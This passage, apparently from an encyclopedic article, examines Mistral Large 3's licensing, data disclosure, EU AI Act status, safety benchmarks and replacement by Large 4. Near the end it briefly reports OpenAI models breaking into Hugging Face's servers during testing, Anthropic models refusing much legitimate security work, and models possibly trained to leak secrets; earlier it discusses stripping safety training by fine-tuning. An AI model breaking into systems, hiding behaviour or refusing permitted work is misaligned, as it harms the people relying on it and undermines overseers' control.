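Mistral's deprecation of Large 3 in October 2026 doesn't oblige other companies to stop selling it. As of April 2026, IBM had announced no withdrawal date for the model, which was absent from the list in IBM's *Foundation model lifecycle*. In late September, IBM still sold it both by the token and by the hour. In June 2026, Microsoft listed Large 3 as generally available with no retirement date. It had already scheduled DeepSeek V3.1, one of the two models Mistral compared with Large 3 at launch, for retirement that July. Microsoft also sold Large 3 directly, whereas Mistral sold Mistral Medium 3 through Microsoft's marketplace.

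IBM promises at least 30 days' notice before it removes another company's model from the shared service, but in practice it has given more. Customers of the first Mistral Large had three months' notice in most regions and five in Toronto, and IBM postponed the removal of Meta's largest Llama 3 model from 29 January to 31 March 2026. Thirty days would still be short for a bank that has to test a replacement before switching.

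With the self-managed software, by contrast, customers who have already installed a model can keep using it after IBM withdraws it, but IBM provides no further updates, according to that software's edition of IBM's *Foundation model lifecycle*.

Customers of the hosted service can upload their own weights and run them as a "custom" model. IBM charges the same hourly GPU rates for these as for its dedicated copies, and Large 3 has no access fee. A customer with a dedicated copy could therefore replace it with an uploaded one at the same price. The insurer with the $53 bill would be worse off, because IBM sells custom models only by the hour. It would have to find another company that still offered Large 3 by the token, or change models.

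## The Apache 2.0 licence, disclosure and safety testing

The Apache 2.0 licence covers Large 3's weights, so a bank can upload the model to IBM's cloud as a custom model, or move it to another host, without asking Mistral. Mistral published far less about how it trained the model, and very little about whether it is safe.

### What the licence allows and requires

Apache 2.0, a software licence from 2004, gives everyone a free and permanent right to copy, change, share and sell the weights. Mistral can't revoke it, so people who had the model kept that right after the deprecation in October 2026.

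Suppose a small company trains Large 3 further on Danish contracts and sells the result to law firms. It may keep its new weights secret and set its own terms for customers. If it gives customers a copy of the weights, it must include the text of the licence, mark the files it changed and keep Mistral's copyright notices. These conditions don't apply if customers only send requests to the company's server, because they receive no copy. The company may say that its product is based on Large 3, but it gets no right to use Mistral's name as a brand. If the model misreads a contract, the company can't claim against Mistral, which supplies the weights without any warranty.

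Apache 2.0 also includes a patent clause. Without it, if Mistral held a patent on some part of the model, it could let people copy the weights and then charge them for running the model. The clause requires each contributor to license, free of charge, any of its patents that its own contribution would necessarily infringe. A user who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses this patent licence on the day the suit is filed. The clause doesn't bind anyone who contributed nothing to Large 3, so another company with a patent on, say, a way of routing tokens to experts can still sue Mistral's users.

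Mistral AI's model card cites Apache 2.0 and then forbids any use that "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third party's rights". Apache 2.0 has no such condition. The sentence is more likely a reminder than an added condition, because infringement is already unlawful and Mistral mentions no extra condition in its announcement. If it is a condition, the model is not under plain Apache 2.0, and a user who published a copyrighted passage that the model had reproduced would breach the licence as well as copyright law. Either way, the user carries the risk, because Apache 2.0 excludes any warranty that the work doesn't infringe other people's rights.

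The terms can depend on where a user gets the model. NVIDIA applies its own community licence and trial terms to the copy it hosts, and lists Apache 2.0 only as "additional information".

### What Mistral kept to itself

The European Open Source AI Index, a database with Dutch public research funding, tracks how much the makers of "open" models release. Its spring 2026 entry for Large 3 credits Mistral with the base weights, the instruct weights and the licence. The editors found no information on the pretraining or fine-tuning data, no training code, no datasheet and no paper, and they describe the model card as mainly a guide to running the model. The entry contains errors. Its model card link leads to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and the editors report finding nothing about hardware, although Mistral's actual card gives the number and type of chips.

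These gaps are company policy. Mistral AI states on a help page that it does not disclose its training datasets or "training logic", to protect its intellectual property and maintain the quality of its models. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores AI companies on disclosure, gave the company zero on all 20 questions about training data in its *Mistral Transparency Report*, which covers Mistral Medium 3. Large 3 would have earned at least one point that Medium 3 missed, because the company named the chips.

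Without the training data, nobody outside Mistral can check whether it included benchmark questions, which would inflate the scores. Outsiders also can't tell whether Large 3 is weak in Maltese because Mistral had little Maltese text or because it filtered out too much of it.

### Whether it is "open source"

The Decoder called Large 3 "fully open source" because of its licence, Apache 2.0, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has approved. The OSI is the American non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. An ordinary program is open source if its source code carries an approved licence, but a language model has no source code in quite that sense, because nobody wrote its weights.

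The OSI published a separate definition of open source for AI in October 2024. It requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold private data, but must list all data that is public or obtainable from third parties, and say where to get it. Large 3 is not open source by this definition, because Mistral released the weights but not the required training code or data information.

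The counterargument is that open-source software is supposed to come in the form programmers prefer for making changes. For a language model, that form is arguably the weights, because almost everyone who adapts a model trains the existing weights a little further. Few organisations could repeat the original training even with the data and code, since it took 3,000 data-centre chips. In Built In's *Mistral AI*, a profile of the company, Atul Deo, the general manager of Amazon Bedrock, values open models because customers can add their own optimisations and fine-tune them in ways a proprietary model doesn't permit. Erika Bahr, the head of the AI company Daxe, adds that banks and hospitals can run them locally. Deo sells access to Mistral's models, but his point holds. However, it supports open weights, and the critics mostly don't deny that weights are useful.

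They object to the effect of the word. Liesenfeld argues that Mistral takes attention away from smaller projects that also publish their data, such as the Swiss model Apertus. He also found the release jarring because Mistral had recently signed an OSI letter supporting open data. His claim that true performance evaluation is impossible without documented data goes too far, since the Potsdam researchers evaluated Large 3 thoroughly with games they ran themselves. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus was the only model that ranked below Large 3 in those games, so a buyer who insisted on full openness might have ended up with a weaker model. But a buyer can prefer Large 3 for good reasons and still call it "open-weight", a term that covers everything Deo and Bahr want from the model.

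### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The words "open source" also matter in law. The EU's AI Act places four duties on companies that release general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give documentation to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
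- publish a summary of the training content.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two. The Act's test for open source is much easier to meet than the OSI's. The licence has to let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the company has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage, but not the data or the training code. Large 3 appears to qualify. Mistral Large 2 would not have, because the European Commission's guidelines rule out licences limited to research or non-commercial use.

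The duties on copyright and the training-data summary apply to open models too. The European Commission dates the rules from 2 August 2025, four months before Large 3 came out, so Mistral owed a summary at launch. It offered a short passage in the technical documentation. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from the digital-policy group Open Future, quotes the passage in full. Mistral names four kinds of data: public information from the internet, datasets licensed from other companies, data "generated synthetically internally", and what users typed into its products and the responses they received. Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, who wrote the piece, found the passage far less detailed than the official template. They thought the same of OpenAI's and Google's disclosures, and suspected that the companies were delaying because enforcement would not begin until August 2026.

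Mistral later published a summary on the template. It last updated the one for the smallest Ministral model on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026). The Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The Lab gives each summary one mark for transparency, which covers whether it is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and another for usefulness to people such as authors who want to enforce their rights. The table shows some of the marks from the Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, out of 100, with transparency first and usefulness second.

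| Model | Overall | Section on crawled data | Section on synthetic and other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 90 / 97 | 100 / not applicable | 100 / not applicable |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 / 47 | 73 / 24 | 92 / 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 / 53 | 61 / 39 | 78 / 58 |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 58 / 58 | 40 / 39 | 57 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 / 48 | 68 / 24 | 51 / 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54 / 58 | 40 / 39 | 26 / 0 |
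| DeepSeek-V4 | 43 / 41 | 0 / 0 | 56 / 58 |

Large 3 gets a C on both measures. It is far behind Apertus but scores higher on usefulness than the three closed American models in the table. DeepSeek, whose weights are also public, did worst, so a company that publishes its weights doesn't necessarily document its data any better.

The weakest section of Large 3's training-data summary is the one on synthetic data, where a company should name the models whose output it trained on. This is the first place to check any suspicion that Mistral trained on DeepSeek's answers. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for one of the small Ministral models names Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3 as sources, and adds that some synthetic data came from unnamed outside suppliers. Large 3's section received less than half the Ministral section's transparency mark, so it presumably discloses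 even less.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives Mistral as an example of a company that doesn't name its crawlers in the section on crawled data, although the template asks for the names. This is a practical problem because website owners need a crawler's name to tell that particular crawler to stay away. In the Ministral summary, Mistral states only that its crawlers are designed to respect such instructions. The researchers do credit Mistral for writing a separate summary for each model, whereas Google covers whole families in one document.

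It isn't clear yet whether Mistral will be fined for any of this. According to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the EU's AI Office is investigating whether companies' summaries comply. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Whether Large 3 crosses the systemic-risk line

The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models in this class, and the company has to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

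Mistral has not disclosed how many operations Large 3 took, but there is a standard estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, the model multiplies by every active parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. With 41 billion active parameters, the number of tokens at the threshold is:

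$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 41 \times 10^{9}} \approx 41 \text{ trillion}$$

An H200 can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs usually reach less than half of the maximum. At 40 per cent, 3,000 of them would need:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 8.4 \text{ million seconds} \approx 97 \text{ days}$$

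That is a plausible length for a flagship's training run, so the hardware doesn't rule out either answer. Mistral also hasn't published the number of training tokens, which would be a better guide. If it used 14.8 trillion, the number DeepSeek reported for V3, training Large 3 would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold, and 36 days. With the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3, it would have taken 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 86 days.

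The Qwen3 case is closer to the threshold than it looks, because the formula ignores the comparisons between tokens in the attention step. If Mistral trained on stretches of 4,096 tokens, and the attention heads are the same sizes as DeepSeek's, these comparisons add about an eighth to the total, which would bring training on 36 trillion tokens almost exactly to the threshold. The Act also counts computation used for later training and for generating synthetic data. The public summary can't show whether the model crossed the threshold, because the highest option on the template is "more than 10 trillion" tokens.

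Mistral appears to place Large 3 below the systemic-risk threshold. *Mistral Large 3.0*, the model's page on the company's AI Governance Hub, classifies both versions as "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. The page gives no calculation to support this, but the classification is probably right, since Large 3 would exceed the threshold only if Mistral had trained it on roughly as much text as Alibaba used, or more.

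A company whose model exceeds the training-compute threshold may still argue that the model is not dangerous enough for the stricter rules. Mistral would have had a decent case by the summer of 2026, when a 26-billion-parameter model from Google outperformed Large 3 in most languages. Training compute is a rough measure of ability, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of compute.

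### What is known about its safety

If Large 3 is below the threshold, the Act doesn't require Mistral to test it for dangerous abilities. Mistral signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The model card has no section on safety. It lists three limitations, which concern reasoning, images and the difficulty of running the model, and does not mention harmful requests, bias or false statements. A position paper, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), proposes a checklist for reporting safety information. Developers would report how a model responds when someone makes a harmful request directly, rephrases it, presents it as role-play or works up to it over several messages.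 They would also report on medical advice, child safety and bias, and estimate how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. Large 3's card contains none of this information.

The Governance Hub page lists release dates and offers the technical documentation as a download, but gives no test results. Elsewhere on its site, Mistral AI commits to "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing" of its models for the ability to produce child-abuse material, but gives no findings there on Large 3. NVIDIA tells anyone who builds the model into a product to test it further with data from their own use.

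Independent results that clearly identify Large 3 are hard to find, though two studies from July 2026 come close. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) sent harmful requests in four languages to a range of models and used a small OpenAI model to score the replies. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. A model listed as "Mistral Large" came last with an average of 0.17. A model would get that score if, for example, it refused 10 per cent of requests, half-answered 14 per cent and fully complied with the rest. On a set of prompts from 2024, "Mistral Large" scored 0.30 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.69. The model tested was most likely Large 3, the newest of that name in July 2026, but the label could also refer to Large 2.

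*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will write posts for influence operations, such as campaigns to spread a conspiracy theory. Mistral's models, from one with 3 billion parameters upwards, all complied with more than 87 per cent of the requests, while Anthropic's current models complied with 9 to 13 per cent. It isn't clear whether Large 3 was one of the Mistral models tested. But size made little difference among those models, which suggests that the high rates come from how Mistral trains them. If so, Large 3 would probably behave similarly.

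Both benchmarks measure how willing a model is to answer, not whether its answers would help someone do harm. A novelist or a security researcher may prefer a model that rarely refuses. There seem to be no comparable tests of Large 3 for bias or deception.

In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters in their makers' services blocked every request before it reached the model. Someone who runs Large 3's open weights on their own server has no such filter unless they install one.

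### The case for and against releasing the weights

Mistral can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. When it corrected the NVFP4 version in September 2026, everyone who had the old files kept them, and the same would happen if someone discovered a dangerous fault. The seller of a closed model, by contrast, can change it overnight and block a customer who misuses it.

Users can also remove the safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they can train a model further for a harmful purpose, undo its safety training or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. They would have little to remove from Large 3. Mistral also released the base model, which was not trained to refuse requests, and if the "Mistral Large" result belongs to Large 3, the instruct model seldom refuses either. Hardware isn't much of an obstacle to a determined group, since renting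 a server costs about $24 an hour.

For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to assess open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning, which means deliberately training them to be harmful. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, training the model in biology and hacking. Mistral reports no such test on Large 3's model card or its Governance Hub page.

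The usual defence of an open-weight release is that it only matters if it adds to what people can already download. Large 3 does well by that standard, since DeepSeek V3.2 was already available and about as popular with voters, and within five months several open-weight models scored more than twice as high on the Artificial Analysis index. Criminals with the hardware to run Large 3 had no reason to choose it for its abilities, though they might have chosen it for its willingness to help with harmful requests. But every company can use the same defence in turn, and the models that anyone can download keep getting stronger. The Singapore document puts them only several months behind the best closed models.

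The benefits are easier to identify. Outsiders could use the published files to see how closely Mistral had followed DeepSeek's design, and they can still compare the weights to check whether it copied more than that. Researchers can rerun an experiment on the same model years later, which they can't do with a closed model that its owner updates or withdraws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also warns that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their makers kept the weights closed. A ministry that runs Large 3 on its own server doesn't have to worry that a supplier will raise the price, change the model or cut off access in a political dispute, although the server's GPUs come from an American company.

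## Replacement by Mistral Large 4

Large 3 was Mistral's flagship for almost eleven months. The company opened a public preview of its successor, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026, published the weights on 29 October, and deprecated Large 3 two days later.

### The missing reasoning version

Mistral appears never to have released the reasoning version of Large 3 that it described as "coming soon" at launch. In a March 2026 post carried by OKX, Artificial Analysis compared the new Small 4 with Mistral's best earlier models, and the only Large 3 among them was the non-reasoning version. On the page deprecating Large 3, Mistral directs users straight to Large 4.

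The most likely explanation is that Mistral stopped making separate reasoning models. Its model card for Small 4 describes the model as a merger of three families: the instruct models, the Magistral reasoning models and the Devstral programming models. Releasing a separate reasoning edition of Large 3 after that would have reversed the change.

Small 4 could also replace Large 3 for much of its use. It accepts images, is licensed under Apache 2.0 and scored higher on the index. At one byte per parameter, its weights take about 119 GB and fit on two H100s, while Large 3 in the same format needs a server with eight H200s. From March, a company that wanted a freely licensed Mistral model had little reason to choose Large 3 unless its own tests favoured it.

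Mistral Medium 3.5 probably also took some of Large 3's customers, though Mistral names only Large 4 as the replacement. Earlier Medium models were closed, but Mistral released this one "as open weights under a Modified MIT license", according to a model card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Mistral's later licensing was closer to Medium 3.5's than to Large 3's.

### What Large 4 is

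Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. It takes in text and images, writes text, and combines instruction-following and reasoning in one model. Mistral's nickname for it, "Le Chonk", comes from a joke in June, when people on Reddit and X invented an enormous Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat", with fake test results and a speed measured in meows per second.

The router works as it did in Large 3. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that each token goes to four of 128 experts, plus a shared one. Since the number of experts is unchanged, the extra parameters must come from bigger experts, more layers or both.

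Sources disagree on whether Large 4 has 49 or 52 billion active parameters because Mistral gave 49 billion in its announcement but put "A52B" in the model's name on Hugging Face. Maier and Cornelißen (2026) explain in *Mistral Large 4*, an article on the German site KIberblick, that the higher figure includes the embedding and output layers, the large vocabulary tables at either end of the network. In Large 3 those tables hold 1.9 billion parameters. The gap between the two figures for Large 4 is 2 to 4 billion, allowing for rounding, so its tables are probably somewhat larger.

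Neither figure is directly comparable with Large 3's 41 billion, which includes the vision encoder. Without the encoder and the vocabulary tables, Large 3 uses about 38 billion parameters per token. Large 4 therefore does roughly 29 per cent more computation per token, although it is 56 per cent larger in total.

The figures for Large 4 in the table come from Maier, Cornelißen and Mistral's own pages.

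| | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 675 billion | About 1.05 trillion |
| Active parameters | 41 billion | 49 billion (52 billion with vocabulary tables) |
| Context window (tokens) | 256,000 | 1 million |
| Reasoning | None | Low, medium or high |
| Training hardware | 3,000 H200s | 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs |
| Languages, according to Mistral | More than 40 | More than 160 |
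| Price per million input tokens | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| Price per million output tokens | $1.50 | $2.10 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License |

Mistral wrote in its announcement that the training data spanned more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. In its documentation, it makes the much stronger claim that the model is "natively fluent in 160+ languages". Large 3 scored less than a quarter as high in Maltese as in English, so buyers who need a less widely spoken language should wait for tests.

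Both token prices rose by 40 per cent, though they are still far below the preview's, which Cornelißen reports as $1.36 and $4.18. The insurer with 20,000 letters a month would pay Mistral $58.80 instead of $42 if Large 4 wrote answers of the same length. It would probably write more, because users can't switch reasoning off in the final version. Mistral replaced the preview's "None" setting with "Low" when it released the weights, so users who chose Large 3 for short, direct replies have no exact equivalent in Large 4. If the model wrote 400 tokens of reasoning before each 400-token summary, the insurer's bill would be $75.60.

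Large 4 also needs a newer server. Cornelißen cites instructions for running it on eight Nvidia B300 chips, or four GB300s for the compressed version. An organisation that had bought eight H200s for Large 3 would have 1,128 GB of memory, and Large 4's weights take up about 1,050 GB at one byte each. That leaves less than 10 GB per GPU for the cache and everything else.

### Training compute and the AI Act

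Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*, VentureBeat's report on the preview, gives the length of the training as roughly two months and the number of GPUs as 4,000, presumably rounded up from Mistral's 3,800. This is enough for a rough estimate of whether Large 4 crossed the AI Act's line for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations. A Blackwell GPU of this type can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and two months is about 5.2 million seconds. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed for Large 3, the total is:

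$$3{,}800 \times 0.4 \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \times 5.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}$$

That is twice the threshold, and an efficiency of about 20 per cent would be enough to reach it. Large 4 is therefore much more likely than Large 3 to fall under the Act's stricter rules.

Mistral published more about safety for Large 4 than it had for Large 3. It reported that Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of harmful hacking requests from three public test sets, against 94 per cent for Kimi K3 and 51 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also ran trials with security companies and state authorities before it released the weights. Maier points out that the refusal rate doesn't measure what happens after someone trains the model to stop refusing. Mistral has admitted that it saw some misuse for hacking during the preview and plans to adjust the safeguards, though this won't change copies already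 downloaded.

### The new licence

Mistral promoted Large 4 as an open-weight model for three weeks without saying what the licence would be. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a French site that checks AI companies' promises, found on 9 October that Mistral's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". The licence turned out to be a custom one, as Franzen had expected.

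The Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License is a modified version of the MIT licence, a short, very permissive software licence. Cornelißen describes its terms in detail. Anyone may use, change, retrain and pass on the weights, for profit or not, with one exception in the licence's second paragraph. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. "Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access to the model through an API or hosted endpoint, with substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data. It doesn't include a product that uses the model for fixed functions, or a service that only forwards requests to a model that someone else runs.

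A company that trained Large 4 further on Danish contracts could still sell the resulting weights to law firms, or sell them a program with a button that summarises a contract. If it let the firms send any prompt they liked to the model on its own server, it would probably need Mistral's permission. Under the licence, this depends on whether customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", but Cornelißen finds no definition of that phrase in it. He advises companies in doubt to ask Mistral first.

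Apache 2.0 puts no such limit on Large 3. The new licence has few advantages over Apache 2.0. Someone who passes on Large 4 only has to include the licence notice, whereas Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they have changed. Unlike Apache 2.0, the standard MIT text has no express patent licence, so users of Large 4 may have less protection than users of Large 3, unless Mistral added its own patent clause.

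Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a similar restriction on hosts but applies it only to groups with more than $20 million in revenue. Mistral's has no minimum, so it applies to a small European hosting company as much as to Amazon. Large 4 also doesn't meet the ordinary definition of open-source software, which doesn't allow a licence to exclude a type of business. Whether Large 3 counted as open source was debatable.

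The change makes commercial sense because restricting hosts lets Mistral keep more of the hosting business for itself. About ten services offered Large 3 on the first day, and none of them needed to pay Mistral for the right. Cornelißen lists only OpenRouter, Nvidia and Microsoft as outside sources for Large 4 at its release.

### Tests of the two models

No published test appears to have compared Large 3 and Large 4 on the same questions under the same conditions. Their Artificial Analysis scores come from different versions of the index. On Mistral's service, Artificial Analysis measured speeds of 81 tokens per second for Large 3 and 161 for Large 4. Large 4 doesn't necessarily finish sooner, because it writes out its reasoning first. At the medium setting, it averaged 14.8 minutes per task in the Artificial Analysis index, while Small 4 averaged 1.7.

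Mistral's evidence for Large 4 is mostly about programming. The company attributes the improvement since the preview to three more weeks of reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, the score rose from 28 to 41 per cent, one point ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. On FrontierCode 2.0, which assesses whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's changes, Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent, compared with 19.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 46 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

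The gain is less clear on the Coding Agent Index, which Artificial Analysis also runs. Mistral reported a score of 49.8 per cent for the preview, which is the average of its scores on three tests (61.7, 59.4 and, on Terminal-Bench, 28.3). The final model scored 48. If the index still averages the same three tests, the final model's Terminal-Bench score of 41 means that it averaged 51.5 on the other two, down from about 60.6 for the preview. Artificial Analysis ran the preview's tests privately before it launched the index's new test program, so the method may have changed. Either way, these figures don't support the "massive improvements" in coding that Mistral announced.

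Users may notice a difference that such tests miss. In blind comparisons by the data company Surge, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's on 64 per cent of prompts, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's on 56 per cent, and to Claude Opus 5.5's on only 22 per cent. Maier cautions that Mistral produced or commissioned many of the favourable results.

### What deprecation means in practice

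Mistral's documentation distinguishes deprecated models from retired ones, which are no longer available. Mistral's page for Large 3 gives no shutdown date, so programs that already call the model through Mistral's API should keep working for now.

Customers would still be wise to start testing a replacement. Mistral's documentation lists 30 March 2025 as the retirement date for the July 2024 version of Large 2, eight months after its release. On the same page, Mistral advises users to move to Large 3, which is now outdated advice. Moving to Large 4 will change the price, answer length and response time as well as the model name in the program. Customers with simple tasks may find Small 4 a closer match.

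People who have downloaded Large 3 keep their rights under the Apache licence, but they are unlikely to get further corrections such as the one to the NVFP4 version in September. Other hosts can keep selling access to Large 3 if Mistral shuts down its own service. Users of Large 4 won't have the same protection, because other hosts will need Mistral's consent.

### Mistral's position among open-model makers

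Mistral claimed at the preview that Large 4 was "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". The available results support this. Large 4's main new American rival was Beam 1.0, which the startup Reflection AI had announced a day earlier. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Franzen reports 62 per cent for Large 4 and 44 per cent for Beam. On FrontierCode 2.0, Large 4 scored 19.7 and Beam scored 2.9.

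The claim leaves out China, where the strongest open models come from. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Cornelißen reports scores of 32 for both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, 30 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 26 for Large 4. The best closed models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, score 59 and 58. According to Maier, Mistral concedes on its model card that Large 4 trails the leading Chinese models. Moonshot had already announced another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for early November, with a score of 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

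Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Fortune that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for coding and especially for cybersecurity (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index contradicts the cybersecurity claim. Large 4 scored 51 per cent, behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 57. It did get the highest score of any model, 82 per cent, on one test in the index, in which a model reproduces a real software flaw and then repairs it. But Mistral explains that several leading closed models scored near zero on that test because they refused the task, so the result is weak evidence of which model is more skilled.

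Large 4 also has no clear advantage on price. In *Mistral Large 4*, an article on the Dutch site IO+, ten Houten (2026) presents the model as combining performance, sovereignty and affordability. Cornelißen reports that an average task in the Artificial Analysis index costs $2.06 with Large 4. That is less than half the cost of GLM-5.3 ($5.01), but more than three times that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ($0.60), which also scores higher.

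Mistral's best argument for Large 4 is that customers can control their own copy of the model. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", because they fear losing access to closed models. In June 2026, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. A similar order would not have affected a bank with its own copy of Large 4.

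Closed models can also refuse legitimate work. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing. Hugging Face's security team turned to Anthropic's models for help, but they refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model. Nolan's account supports Mistral's case for open weights, but the team's replacement model came from the Chinese company Z.ai.

To win such customers, Mistral has to persuade them not to use Chinese models, which are often better. Stock argued that Chinese models might become subject to export controls, and that their makers could train them to leak a company's secrets. The first reason is weakened by his own point that nobody can cut off access to weights once they are public. Export controls could only stop a customer from getting the next version. The second is a real concern, since hidden behaviour is hard to find by inspecting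 weights. But it applies to some extent to any model with undisclosed training data, and a customer who prefers Mistral is mostly trusting the company and the laws it operates under. Mistral may not object to Chinese models as strongly as Stock's remarks suggest. Artificial Analysis lists GLM-5.2 among the eleven models Mistral offers, so unless the entry is a mistake, Mistral sells access to a Chinese model itself.

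Large 4 is the strongest choice for buyers who have ruled out both Chinese models and closed American ones. Mistral also offers to host it in Europe under European law, without relying on other digital service providers. IBM's shared copy of Large 3 in Dallas never provided this. But the new licence makes these buyers more dependent on Mistral. A ministry could have rented Large 3 from any European hosting company that offered it, but to use Large 4 it must run its own server or rent from Mistral or a host Mistral approves.
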